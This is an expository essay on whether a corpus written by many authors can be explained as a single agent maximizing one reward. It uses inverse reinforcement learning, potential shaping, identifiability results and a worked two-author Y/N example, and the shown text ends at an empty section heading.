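# Can a text corpus written by many authors be explained as optimizing a single reward?

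## A corpus as behaviour, and what it means to explain it by a reward

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers collect a corpus of books, news articles, computer code and forum threads, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model until it gives high probability to the token that comes next. Millions of people wrote that text for different purposes, such as selling something, teaching, or winning an argument.

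Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward from a record of what an agent did. A reward is a function that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the method looks for one under which the behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect a high total. Researchers have used it to study animals and to teach machines tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. A corpus is also a record of what people did, so we can ask whether a single agent pursuing a single reward could have produced all of it, and whether we could learn much from that reward about the people who wrote it.

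Two published answers seem to conflict but are compatible, and explaining why requires some definitions. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward, which can be extracted without further training. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) finds many agents in the same kind of training data, but no coherent set of beliefs for the corpus as a whole.

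### Text as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's circumstances as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for what state comes next, and a reward. Text fits this description easily. The state is the prefix, or everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the prefix. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) give an example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. From the state "The color of the sky", the action "is" leads to the state "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" then finishes the sentence.

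A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, so for text it gives the probability of each next token after each prefix. Multiplying these along a document gives the probability of the document, a factorization that Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take as their starting point:

p(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · π(x₃ | x₁x₂) · …

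This process differs from a robot's in two ways. Appending a given token to a given text always produces the same next state, with no randomness. The state also contains everything written so far in the document, so a reward defined on the state can depend on all of that text.

The factorization works for any probability distribution over documents, so every corpus corresponds to some policy, however many people wrote it. None of them needs to have followed that policy. The left-to-right factorization is a way to represent the distribution and doesn't describe how people write, which involves deleting sentences, moving paragraphs and deciding on the ending first.

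Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process with a missing reward function, because a paragraph, unlike a game of Go, does not come with a score.

### Prediction as behaviour cloning

The simplest way to learn from recorded behaviour is to copy it. Behaviour cloning collects pairs of states and actions and picks the policy under which those actions were most probable. For text, that means choosing π to maximize the sum, over all documents and all positions, of

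log π(token | prefix).

This is exactly the objective of next-token prediction, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, spell out.

That objective contains no reward and doesn't assume that the people being copied were good at anything. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that the "expert" in their analysis can be any policy, optimal or not. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that most imitation-learning algorithms do assume every demonstration came from the optimal policy. That assumption would be far from true of web text. The paper drops it and models several demonstrators of unknown and unequal skill.

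What does cloning arrive at when the demonstrators differ? Suppose author i wrote a share wᵢ of the documents and produces document x with probability pᵢ(x). Pick an author at random according to those shares, then a document from that author, and the result follows the population mixture:

p(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x)

The shares are based on documents rather than people, so someone who posts a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as someone who posts once.

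A policy's average log loss on documents from p equals the entropy of p, which no policy can change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy gives every document the same probability as p does. The best possible predictor is therefore the mixture itself. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same fact for models trained on human chess games, where the ideal learner reproduces the average of the players' move distributions.

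That is the limit of unlimited data. For finite data, Rohatgi and colleagues quote a guarantee from Foster and colleagues. Take n documents and a finite set of candidate policies that includes the true one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) between the learned policy and the true one is at most

2 ln(number of candidates / δ) / n.

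With a million candidates, 100,000 documents and δ at one per cent, the bound is about 0.0004. It does not depend on the length of the documents.

The guarantee depends on the true policy being among the candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if it is missing, the error of next-token prediction can grow with document length, even when the candidates include a close approximation. A large, well-trained predictor approaches the mixture, but real models have finite capacity and the population that wrote the web is complicated, so we can't safely say that any actual model equals it.

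### The two-author corpus

As a small example, suppose each document consists of two tokens, each either Y or N. Type A authors wrote 60 per cent of the documents, and they write Y with probability 0.9 at each position. Type B authors wrote the other 40 per cent, and they write N with probability 0.9 at each position.

| Document | Type A | Type B | Population mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| YY | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
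| YN | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| NY | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| NN | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The entry for YY, for instance, is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49.

In a typical sample of 10,000 such documents, about 5,800 begin with Y, and 4,900 of those continue with Y. Maximum likelihood matches these frequencies, so the cloned policy writes Y first with probability 0.58. The probability that it writes Y second is 4,900/5,800, or 0.845, after a first Y and 900/4,200, or 0.214, after a first N.

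No author behaves like that. Type A writes Y nine times in ten whatever came before, and type B one time in ten whatever came before. The cloned policy depends on the prefix although neither author's does, and the reason lies in the algebra of mixtures. The probability of token a after prefix h is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of h:

p(a | h) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(h) pᵢ(a | h) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(h)

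By Bayes' rule, wᵢ pᵢ(h) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(h) is the probability that author i wrote the document, given the prefix. Call it P(i | h), and the formula becomes the next-token rule:

p(a | h) = Σᵢ P(i | h) pᵢ(a | h)

The prefix is evidence about the author. Before the first token, the probability that the author is type A is 0.6. If the first token is Y, that probability rises to 0.54/0.58, or 0.931. The probability that the second token is also Y is then 0.931 × 0.9 + 0.069 × 0.1 = 0.845, the same result as counting.

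If the weights stayed fixed at 0.6 and 0.4 regardless of the prefix, Y would have probability 0.58 at both positions, and the document YY would have probability 0.336 instead of the 0.49 it has in the corpus. Zhang and colleagues use fixed weights because a randomly chosen expert labels each input in their setting, and they note that other sampling schemes could lead to Bayesian weighting. Predicting text requires Bayesian weighting because whoever wrote the first half of a sentence usually wrote the second half too. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) arrives at the same formula with a hidden "concept" in place of the author. The paper uses it to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which shift probability towards the concept they share.

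Trained networks learn to track the author, at least in clean conditions. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of contributor in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network produced, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author, and 36 per cent only with an O-type author. A linear classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions in 89 per cent of cases.

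Real prose also carries evidence of this kind. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate GPT-2 model on each of eight authors and checked which model best predicted unseen text. In all eight cases, it was the right author's model. This amounts to comparing pᵢ(h) across authors with equal weights. Function words such as "the" and "of" carried part of the signal on their own. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) re-identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision from pseudonymous profiles and conversations, though the clues there included facts the users revealed as well as their style.

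The word "author" can be taken more or less literally. Andreas means a person at a particular moment, with particular beliefs and a particular purpose in writing, and concedes that some text comes from automated processes with no purpose. A single document can also have several voices, as when a news story quotes people who disagree with its reporter or a forum thread has a dozen writers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) accordingly refers to personas, which include fictional characters as well as real people, and describes a newly trained model as able to simulate a great many of them. The mixture formula works with any of these definitions, because it needs only a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout a document and affects what comes next.

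### Rewards, and agents who pursue them

Let r(h, a) be the reward for writing token a after prefix h, and let an agent's total for a document be the sum of its rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the standard definitions, which simplify slightly for text. The value of an action, Q\*(h, a), is the reward it earns now plus the highest total the agent could still collect afterwards. An action is optimal if no other action after the same prefix has a higher value. An optimal policy gives positive probability only to optimal actions, and an exact maximizer is an agent that follows such a policy. If several actions tie for the highest value, an exact maximizer may choose among them in any proportions.

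People make mistakes, so many researchers prefer a noisier standard. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | h) = exp(β Q\*(h, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(h, b))

The number β sets how strongly value influences choice. When β is zero, the agent picks uniformly at random, and as β grows, it behaves more like an exact maximizer. An agent with β = ln 9 (about 2.2) that gets one point for every Y and nothing for N writes Y with probability 0.9 at each position, which makes it a type A author. Type B is the same agent with the point given for N instead. But a person with no aim who chose each letter by tossing a weighted coin would produce the same distribution of documents.

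Li and colleagues use a similar model, in which the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for the randomness of its choices. This agent takes its own future randomness into account when it values an action, whereas the Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it would choose perfectly from then on. The two models coincide for the last token of a document, because no later choices remain.

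Inverse reinforcement learning applies these definitions in reverse, extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and noted there that a large set of rewards typically fits. Rationalizing behaviour means finding one reward in that set. Identifying the reward is much harder, because it requires showing that only one candidate fits the data, up to harmless changes. Which of the two is needed depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward used to aid imitation can misstate the demonstrator's motives and still work, but a reward used to understand those motives must state them correctly. For a corpus, the main interest is in understanding motives.

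### What the question leaves open

We can't say whether this corpus can be rationalized until we specify what counts as rational, what the reward may depend on, and which situations it has to cover. The two-author corpus shows that the answer changes with each of these choices.

What the corpus implies about the reward depends on the standard of rationality. If an exact maximizer wrote the corpus, all four documents must earn the same total reward, because all four occur. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, but it also fits any other corpus of two-token documents. An exact maximizer can choose at random only among options that tie. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) includes a proof that no reward of the usual kind makes a random policy the unique optimum, with equal chances of rock, paper and scissors as its example. The Boltzmann standard, by contrast, requires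 a specific difference in reward. After a first Y, a second Y is 5.4 times as likely as an N, so with β set to 1 the reward for Y there must exceed the reward for N by ln 5.4, about 1.69.

After a first N, N is 3.7 times as common as Y in the corpus, so the reward for Y must be about 1.30 lower than the reward for N. A reward that depends only on the token cannot make Y both 1.69 higher than N and 1.30 lower. A reward that also depends on the prefix can, but this allows so much freedom that some reward always fits.

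The same restriction also limits exact maximizers. Suppose the reward depends on the token and its position but not on the prefix, and suppose YY and NN tie for the highest total. Together, YN and NY use the same four token rewards as YY and NN, so the two pairs have the same combined total. Neither YN nor NY can exceed the maximum, so both must equal it. Such a reward therefore can't make YY and NN the only optimal texts. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends on the current state and action but not on the history. In text the state is the history, so this kind of limit arises only if we restrict the reward to part of the state.

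Whether a reward explains the corpus depends just as much on the range of situations it must cover. The token-only reward with a gap of 1.69 accounts for second tokens that follow a first Y, but it fails once the range includes documents that begin with N. The range can also include different authors. After a first Y, type A favours Y by nine to one and type B favours N by nine to one. Under the Boltzmann standard, one reward can reproduce their pooled behaviour, but no single reward fits each type separately, even if each has its own positive β. Exact maximizers can be easier to reconcile because they may break ties in any way.

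The range may also extend beyond the corpus to new prefixes, which people constantly type into language models. Skalse and Abate find that, for the standard models of rationality, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless if the reward is used in the environment it was inferred from, but the reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new environment.

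## Why some reward always fits

If the reward may depend on the whole prefix and the agent is noisy, it is easy to write down a reward that fits any corpus. Pay each token the logarithm of its probability in the corpus:

r(h, a) = log p(a | h)

An agent that writes document x therefore receives a total reward of log p(x). The log-probability rewards for the two-author corpus are as follows, rounded to two decimals.

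| Document | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| YY | −0.54 | −0.17 | −0.71 |
| YN | −0.54 | −1.86 | −2.41 |
| NY | −0.87 | −1.54 | −2.41 |
| NN | −0.87 | −0.24 | −1.11 |

Now take an agent that maximizes its expected reward plus the entropy of its own choices, as in the model that Li and colleagues use. The entropy of a distribution q over documents is the average of −log q(x), so an agent that writes documents according to q scores

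E_q[log p(x) − log q(x)] = −KL(q ‖ p).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so the best possible score is zero, and only the policy that reproduces the corpus reaches it. An agent that always writes YY gets the highest possible reward, −0.71, but it has no entropy, so its score is also −0.71. The corpus policy gets an average reward of −1.15, and adding its entropy of 1.15 brings its score to zero.

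The argument does not depend on who wrote the text or how many authors there were. It requires only full support, meaning that every token has a positive probability after every prefix, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A language model meets this condition because the last step of its computation exponentiates a score for each token.

If the entropy is weighted by λ, the reward becomes λ log p(a | h). As λ approaches zero, the agent becomes an exact maximizer, a limit that *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes as a smoothed maximum becoming a true one. The reward also shrinks to zero everywhere, leaving the same zero reward that already fitted exact maximizers without explaining their behaviour.

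The reward needs a small change for the Boltzmann-rational agent, which ignores the randomness in its own future choices. Each token's reward becomes λ log(a/b), where a is the token's probability and b is the probability of the most likely token after the same prefix. The best continuation from any prefix then has a total reward of zero, so a token's value equals its own reward. Choosing tokens with probability proportional to exp(value/λ) therefore reproduces p.

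### The general theorem

The log-probability reward is one member of a large family, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe completely. They consider an agent with an entropy bonus in a single known environment. Take any policy π with full support and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward makes π optimal and makes v(s) the total, entropy included, that the agent expects from state s onwards:

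r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In text the next state is certain, documents end, and there is no need for a discount, so the formula becomes

r(h, a) = λ log p(a | h) + v(h) − v(ha),

where ha is the prefix h with the token a appended, and v is zero for a finished document.

The proof for text works backwards from finished documents, where v is correct by definition. Suppose v gives the correct value of every prefix one token longer than h. The value of writing a after h is then r(h, a) + v(ha), which equals λ log p(a | h) + v(h). For an agent with an entropy bonus, the value of h is λ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(value of token/λ) over all tokens. This equals v(h) because the probabilities p(a | h) sum to one, so v is correct for h too. The agent picks each token with probability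 exp((value of token − value of h)/λ), which equals p(a | h). Repeating the argument extends the result back to the empty prefix. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the log-probability reward.

Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves n numbers in the reward free, one for each state. The two-author corpus has three unfinished prefixes (the empty one, Y and N) and two tokens, so its reward has six entries. The policy fixes three of them and leaves three free.

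### Potential shaping

Changing v changes the reward by a difference between the values of two successive states, which is called potential shaping. When we add these differences along a document, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only v at the start. Every document's total reward therefore changes by the same constant, and choices between documents stay the same.

The token rewards can change a great deal, however. One choice of v gives the first token zero reward and the second the log-probability of the whole document, so the agent appears to care only about finished texts. Another adds ten points for opening with Y and subtracts ten points for whatever token comes next. The agent then appears to like opening with Y and dislike continuing, but it writes the same corpus.

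*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if an agent is Boltzmann-rational and its noise level is known, its policy determines its reward up to two kinds of change. One is shaping, and the other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. In text, each action has only one outcome, so only shaping is left.

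The corpus determines each document's total reward, up to a constant. That total is λ times the document's log-probability, so it only reflects how often the population wrote the document.

### Logits as values

Several papers on language models contain versions of this result. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. An agent with an entropy bonus uses the same formula to turn the values of its actions into probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) conclude in *From r to Q* that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, where "soft" means that the action values include the entropy bonus. They warn that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved.

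Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In this setting, the agent is penalized, with weight λ, for departing from a reference model. The reward that explains a policy is then, up to shaping, λ times the difference between the policy's log-probability and the reference's. If the corpus distribution is both the policy and the reference, this reward is zero everywhere. So even the log-probability reward depends on an assumption about what the agent would do without any reward. Using plain entropy assumes that it would choose tokens uniformly.

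In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) start from the chain rule, which factorizes any distribution over documents from left to right, and derive the equation that defines an optimal agent with an entropy bonus. Because the chain rule holds for every distribution, the equation has a solution for every distribution, so some reward always fits. To check this, they trained two kinds of tiny network on synthetic text, one that scored whole sequences and one that predicted the next token. Both reached the same minimum loss.

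Li and colleagues connect the result to inverse reinforcement learning. They take a known method that looks for the action values Q which maximize, over all the tokens in a dataset,

Q(h, a) − α log Σ_b exp(Q(h, b)/α),

where α plays the part of λ. Their first proposition is that a trained model's logits solve this problem. The expression is simply α times the log-probability of the token under the policy that Q implies, so maximizing it is next-token prediction. Subtracting the value of the next prefix from each logit then gives what they call the endogenous reward, which is the log-probability reward up to shaping.

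It's reasonable to call this inverse reinforcement learning, because a published algorithm uses the same objective. But the objective assumes that the demonstrator maximizes a reward plus entropy, and it has a solution even if that assumption is false.

### An expert assembled from two authors

Li and colleagues then ask how good the extracted reward is. They accept that even full knowledge of the expert's policy would not reveal the true reward, so their first theorem compares the choices that the true and extracted rewards imply between pairs of documents. Its assumptions are that the expert is optimal, with an entropy bonus, for some unknown true reward, and that the model's log-probability for any token differs from the expert's by at most ε. Then, for documents of H tokens, the probability of preferring one document to another under the extracted reward is within αHε/2 of the probability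 under the true reward. With α set to 1 and 1,000 tokens, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.002, since two probabilities can't differ by more than one.

For a corpus, the theorem's important assumption is that the expert is optimal for the true reward. The population mixture satisfies this assumption whether or not any individual author optimizes a reward. If the true reward is defined as α log p(a | h), the mixture is optimal for it by the argument at the start of this section. The theorem is then correct, but its "expert" need not resemble anyone who contributed to the corpus.

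In the two-author corpus, the probability of preferring YY to NN under the true reward in this sense is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.33), or about 60 per cent. Under its own reward, type A prefers YY about 99 per cent of the time, and type B about 1 per cent. The 60 per cent comes from the proportion of documents that type A wrote.

Neither type of author is optimal for the fitted reward that supposedly explains the corpus. Counting reward and entropy together, a type A author scores −0.37 and a type B author scores −0.69, while the imaginary agent that reproduces the mixture scores zero. Someone who tosses a fair coin for each letter scores −0.27, which is better than either type of author.

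According to a second theorem, training a model to maximize the extracted reward can bring its performance, measured by the true reward without the entropy bonus, closer to the expert's. The bound on the shortfall grows with the square of document length for the original model, but only linearly for the retrained one. In the two-author corpus, the policy that performs best writes YY every time and scores −0.71, compared with the corpus average of −1.15. It improves on the expert by never writing the document that type B authors wrote most.

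So satisfying the theorem's assumption is no evidence that a corpus's authors share an aim. The assumption would hold whether all the authors wanted the same thing or half of them wrote to refute the other half.

### Uniqueness by convention

If shaping were the only obstacle, fixing the potential v might seem to reveal the real reward. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) claim to do this in *LC-ERD*, a method for improving a model's reasoning with rewards extracted from the model itself. They argue that the model must normalize its probabilities at every step, that this fixes v, and that the recovered reward is therefore the unique one with the smallest norm, or overall size.

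Normalization doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. Adding five to every logit after some prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so the training loss too. The gradient that Chen and colleagues derive contains only the difference between the model's probabilities and the data's, so it is zero when the two agree, however far the logits have been shifted. Rafailov and colleagues identify this free shift with the shaping potential.

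Choosing the smallest reward gives a single answer, but the answer depends on how we measure size. If we minimize the sum of the squares of the six token rewards in the two-author corpus, the reward for a second Y after a first is 0.88. If we weight each square by how often the token occurs in that position, that reward is 0.35. The log-probability reward for the same token is −0.17. All three rewards produce the same corpus. Any of these rules would also give a unique reward for a file of coin tosses.

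Chen and colleagues also claim that the extracted reward converges during training to the "ground-truth energy field" that generated the corpus. Every distribution with full support has such a field, its log-probability, so the claim adds no information about where the text came from. Elsewhere in the paper, they more accurately describe the basic signal as measuring statistical likelihood, not the soundness of a deduction.

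### The triviality objection

A loaded die shows six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. By the construction above, it can be described as an agent with an entropy bonus that receives a reward of −0.69 for a six and −2.30 for any other face. This description adds nothing to our knowledge of dice, and the objection is that the log-probability reward is equally uninformative about authors.

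*Simulators* (Janus, 2022), an influential essay on how to think about models trained by prediction, argues that anything can be trivially modelled as a utility maximizer, but that a utility function is a poor explanation or compression of a language model's training data. The essay gives three reasons. People in the data seldom act optimally for their goals, because they follow habits, change their minds and have little time to think. Different passages serve conflicting goals. And much of the text doesn't pursue a goal in any useful sense; predicting the year in a timestamp, for example, depends on facts about the world.

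The first two reasons have less force against a noisy agent whose reward can depend on the entire prefix. Such a model can treat fickleness as noise and conflict as dependence on context. But its reward assigns a separate number to every token after every prefix, and the counting argument shows that, stored as a table, this reward is larger than the policy it is supposed to explain. Li and colleagues note that extracting a second reward from the policy that maximizes the first brings no further gain, because that policy is already optimal for the second reward. But every policy with full support is optimal for the reward extracted from it, so this property does not set that policy apart.

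### When a reward is worth having

Although some reward always fits, a reward can still be useful if it is simpler than the policy, or if it predicts behaviour that the policy doesn't cover. In Go, the reward can be as short as "one point for a win" because the agent does the planning, while a policy for playing well has to cover more positions than anyone could list.

The log-probability reward lacks this advantage. It corresponds to v = 0, so every prefix has the same value and the agent never needs to look ahead. The reward already includes any foresight the writers had. To find a simpler reward, we would have to search for another v that moves the planning from the reward to the agent. Blondel and colleagues explain why such a v might exist. A model's logits must combine the immediate reward with the value of every possible continuation, and the reward alone might be easier to describe.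 They leave it to future work to compare how hard the two are to learn.

A simple reward that fits a corpus can still misdescribe its authors' preferences, as the two-author corpus shows. Suppose the reward is 0.20 for each Y, plus 1.50 if the second token matches the first. An agent with an entropy bonus and λ = 1 then reproduces all four document probabilities to two decimals. This reward takes two numbers, while the policy takes three. No author cares about repetition, although the obvious reading of the reward is that they strongly prefer it and slightly prefer Y. The tokens tend to match because the same person writes both.

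The simple reward for repetition fits everything in the corpus but gives the wrong probabilities when the same authors write a third token. After YN, the evidence about who is writing cancels out, and the next token is Y with probability 0.58. An agent rewarded for matching each token to the one before would write Y with probability 0.21. If the reward is instead for matching the first token, the probability is 0.845.

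The choice of v begins to matter when we predict what people will do under new conditions. Cao and colleagues start from the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when the policies around them change, so a rule fitted to past behaviour can fail under a new policy. To predict behaviour under the new policy, we need to know the particular rewards people face. Suppose an editor limits every document in the two-author corpus to one token. The log-probability reward predicts Y with probability 0.58. The version that rewards only the second token predicts Y with probability 0.50, and the version that gives ten extra points for opening with Y predicts Y almost every time. The three were indistinguishable when every document had two tokens. The first is right here because these authors never look ahead. For authors who do plan, the corpus alone can't show which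 reward is right, although observing the same people in a sufficiently different environment can.

Some evidence suggests that log-probabilities carry useful information about texts outside the training data. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) study supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers to instructions, and prove a result similar to the one for pre-training. They then score each token by its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning. When they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a worked answer about overtime pay, the wrong digit received a low score. This makes the score a plausible detector of errors, but a model that had only learned how such calculations usually go would also give the wrong digit a low score, even if the people who wrote the calculations shared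 no aim.

The log-probability reward explains a corpus in the stronger sense only if someone can find a shaped version of it with a much shorter description than the policy. They would have to fix that version before seeing new data, then use it to predict what the same population writes under changed conditions, such as a length limit or a different readership. Its predictions would have to be better than those of the next-token predictor from which they extracted it.

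## Authors who maximize exactly but want different things

The log-probability reward fits every corpus because an entropy bonus rewards the agent for varying what it writes. Without the bonus, the agent is an exact maximizer and writes only texts with the highest total reward. Suppose every author in a corpus is an exact maximizer, but they maximize different rewards. A single reward then explains the whole corpus only if every author is optimal under it, which is a much harder condition to meet.

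### Visit frequencies

The argument is short if we describe a policy by d(h, a), the expected number of times it writes token a after prefix h. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses these visit frequencies, called an occupancy measure, to infer rewards from several demonstrators at once. Its version discounts later visits, because a robot can return to the same state many times. A document passes through each prefix at most once, so d(h, a) is the probability that a document begins with h followed by a.

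The policy's expected total reward is

J(r) = Σ r(h, a) d(h, a),

summed over all prefixes and tokens, which is linear in the visit frequencies. In the two-author corpus, the population mixture writes Y first with frequency 0.58. It writes Y second with frequency 0.49 after a Y and 0.09 after an N. A reward of one point per Y therefore has an expected total of 1.16.

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers a policy from its visit frequencies by dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the total for that state, as we did when counting documents to find the cloned policy. This recovers everything except what the policy would do after prefixes it never reaches.

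When authors are mixed, the probability that a document begins in a certain way is the weighted average of the authors' probabilities, so visit frequencies and expected totals are weighted averages too. At one point per Y, type A's expected total is 1.8 and type B's is 0.2, and the weighted average, 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, is again 1.16.

The converse also holds. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies processes that eventually stop, as documents do, and finds that finite mixtures of deterministic policies can achieve any expected reward that any policy can. An author who tosses a coin to choose between YY and NN has the same visit frequencies as a population in which half always write YY and half always write NN, so every reward gives the two the same expected total.

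### When a mixture is optimal

Let M be the highest expected total that any policy can get under a reward r, and let Jᵢ be author i's expected total. The mixture's total is the weighted average of the Jᵢ, so its shortfall is the weighted average of theirs:

M − J(mixture) = Σᵢ wᵢ (M − Jᵢ)

No term on the right can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly when every author with positive weight has zero shortfall. A mixture is therefore optimal for a reward if and only if every author with positive weight is optimal for it. The set of rewards that fit the mixture is the intersection of the sets that fit each of these authors.

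Kim and colleagues build their method on such an intersection. They allow each demonstrator to fall short of the optimum by up to a given amount, which is zero for an exact maximizer. They prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that fit. If the new demonstrator is an exact maximizer, the set shrinks whenever that demonstrator does something no earlier one did.

Their demonstrators all attempt the same task with varying success, so the true reward is always in the intersection. A corpus's writers, however, may have no reward in common except one that assigns the same value to everything. Kim and colleagues call this constant reward degenerate because it can't distinguish the demonstrators' behaviour from any other.

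The weights don't affect the intersection as long as they are positive, so an author who wrote one document in a billion can rule out a reward that suits everyone else. The weights do matter if we ask only for approximate optimality. By the formula above, if the mixture falls short by ε, author i may fall short by as much as ε/wᵢ. Suppose 99 per cent of documents come from people who always write YY and 1 per cent from people who always write NN. A reward of 1 for YY and 0 for any other text gives the mixture 0.99 out of a possible 1, but gives the second group 0. A corpus can therefore be nearly optimal for a reward that is entirely wrong about a minority of its authors.

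### When every text occurs

Any distribution over documents is also a mixture of imaginary authors who each write one document over and over. By the intersection result, every document with positive probability must have the highest total reward. If every possible text has positive probability, all texts have the same total reward.

The rewards for single tokens can still differ, but only by potential shaping. All continuations of a prefix h must earn the same remaining total, v(h), so the reward for writing a after h must be v(h) − v(ha). *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* reaches the same conclusion from a general characterization of optimal policies. For any reward, each state has a non-empty set of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal if it uses only those. Conversely, an optimal policy must use only optimal actions in the states it can reach, but not necessarily in other states.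 If an optimal policy uses every action in every state, then every action must be optimal, and so must every policy.

A language model gives every token a positive probability. If we treat it as an exact maximizer, all texts, including gibberish, must have the same reward. This conclusion depends entirely on the tails of the distribution, because a text with probability 10⁻³⁰ constrains the reward as much as one with probability one half.

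A real corpus is finite and contains almost none of the possible texts. A non-constant reward can make every author optimal by giving one point to each text in the corpus and zero to any other. But this reward only lists the corpus, and would give zero to anything new the same people write. If we assume that authors maximize exactly, we have to restrict the form of the reward to infer more than a constant or a list.

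### Always YY or always NN

Suppose type A authors always write YY and type B authors always write NN, still in shares of 60 and 40 per cent. If type A's reward is one point per Y, YY earns two points and NN earns none, so writing NN is not optimal under that reward. Likewise, writing YY is not optimal under type B's reward of one point per N.

A reward on whole documents can fit both types of author. If it gives one point when the two tokens match and zero otherwise, YY and NN score one, while YN and NY score zero. This reward isn't trivial, since it rules out the two texts that nobody writes. But like the earlier reward for repetition, it doesn't describe what either type of author wants.

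If a reward adds up position by position and YY and NN are both optimal, then YN and NY must tie with them, as shown earlier. YY and NY differ only in their first token, and YY and YN only in their second, so Y and N must get the same reward as each other in each position. Such a reward therefore gives all four sequences the same total and can't distinguish between them.

Suppose a reward scores the word at each position separately and adds the scores. If "She was born" and "They were married" are both optimal, then all eight sentences that take each word from one or the other are optimal too, including "She were married". Longer texts make the problem worse, because two documents that differ in 20 places produce more than a million such combinations.

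### Sets of policies that no reward singles out

Abel and colleagues study this problem for decision processes in general. They start with a set of acceptable deterministic policies and look for a reward that makes every policy in the set optimal and every other deterministic policy worse. This condition is stricter than rationalization, which a reward of zero everywhere always achieves because it makes every policy optimal. For a corpus, the reward would also have to make text that nobody writes suboptimal.

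Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. There are two such policies, and any reward on states and actions that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states. If the state is the position in the document, this example is the corpus of YY and NN with the labels swapped at one position.

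In Abel and colleagues' more familiar example, a robot should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a reward that depends only on the robot's current square and move can't reflect that.

To measure how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues generated small random processes, usually with four states, three actions (and so 81 deterministic policies) and a discount factor of 0.95. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, with two policies per set unless they were varying the size, and tested whether any reward singled out each set. In nearly every setting, some sets failed the test. The share that succeeded fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them differed more from one another. One would expect the same trend for a corpus with more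 authors and more varied aims, though they warn that the trends probably depend on the processes they chose.

The test is a linear program. It computes the visit frequencies of the acceptable policies and of every policy that differs from one of them in a single state, then looks for a reward that separates the two groups. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but that size is enormous for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁴² prefixes of nine tokens.

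### Thresholds and several rewards

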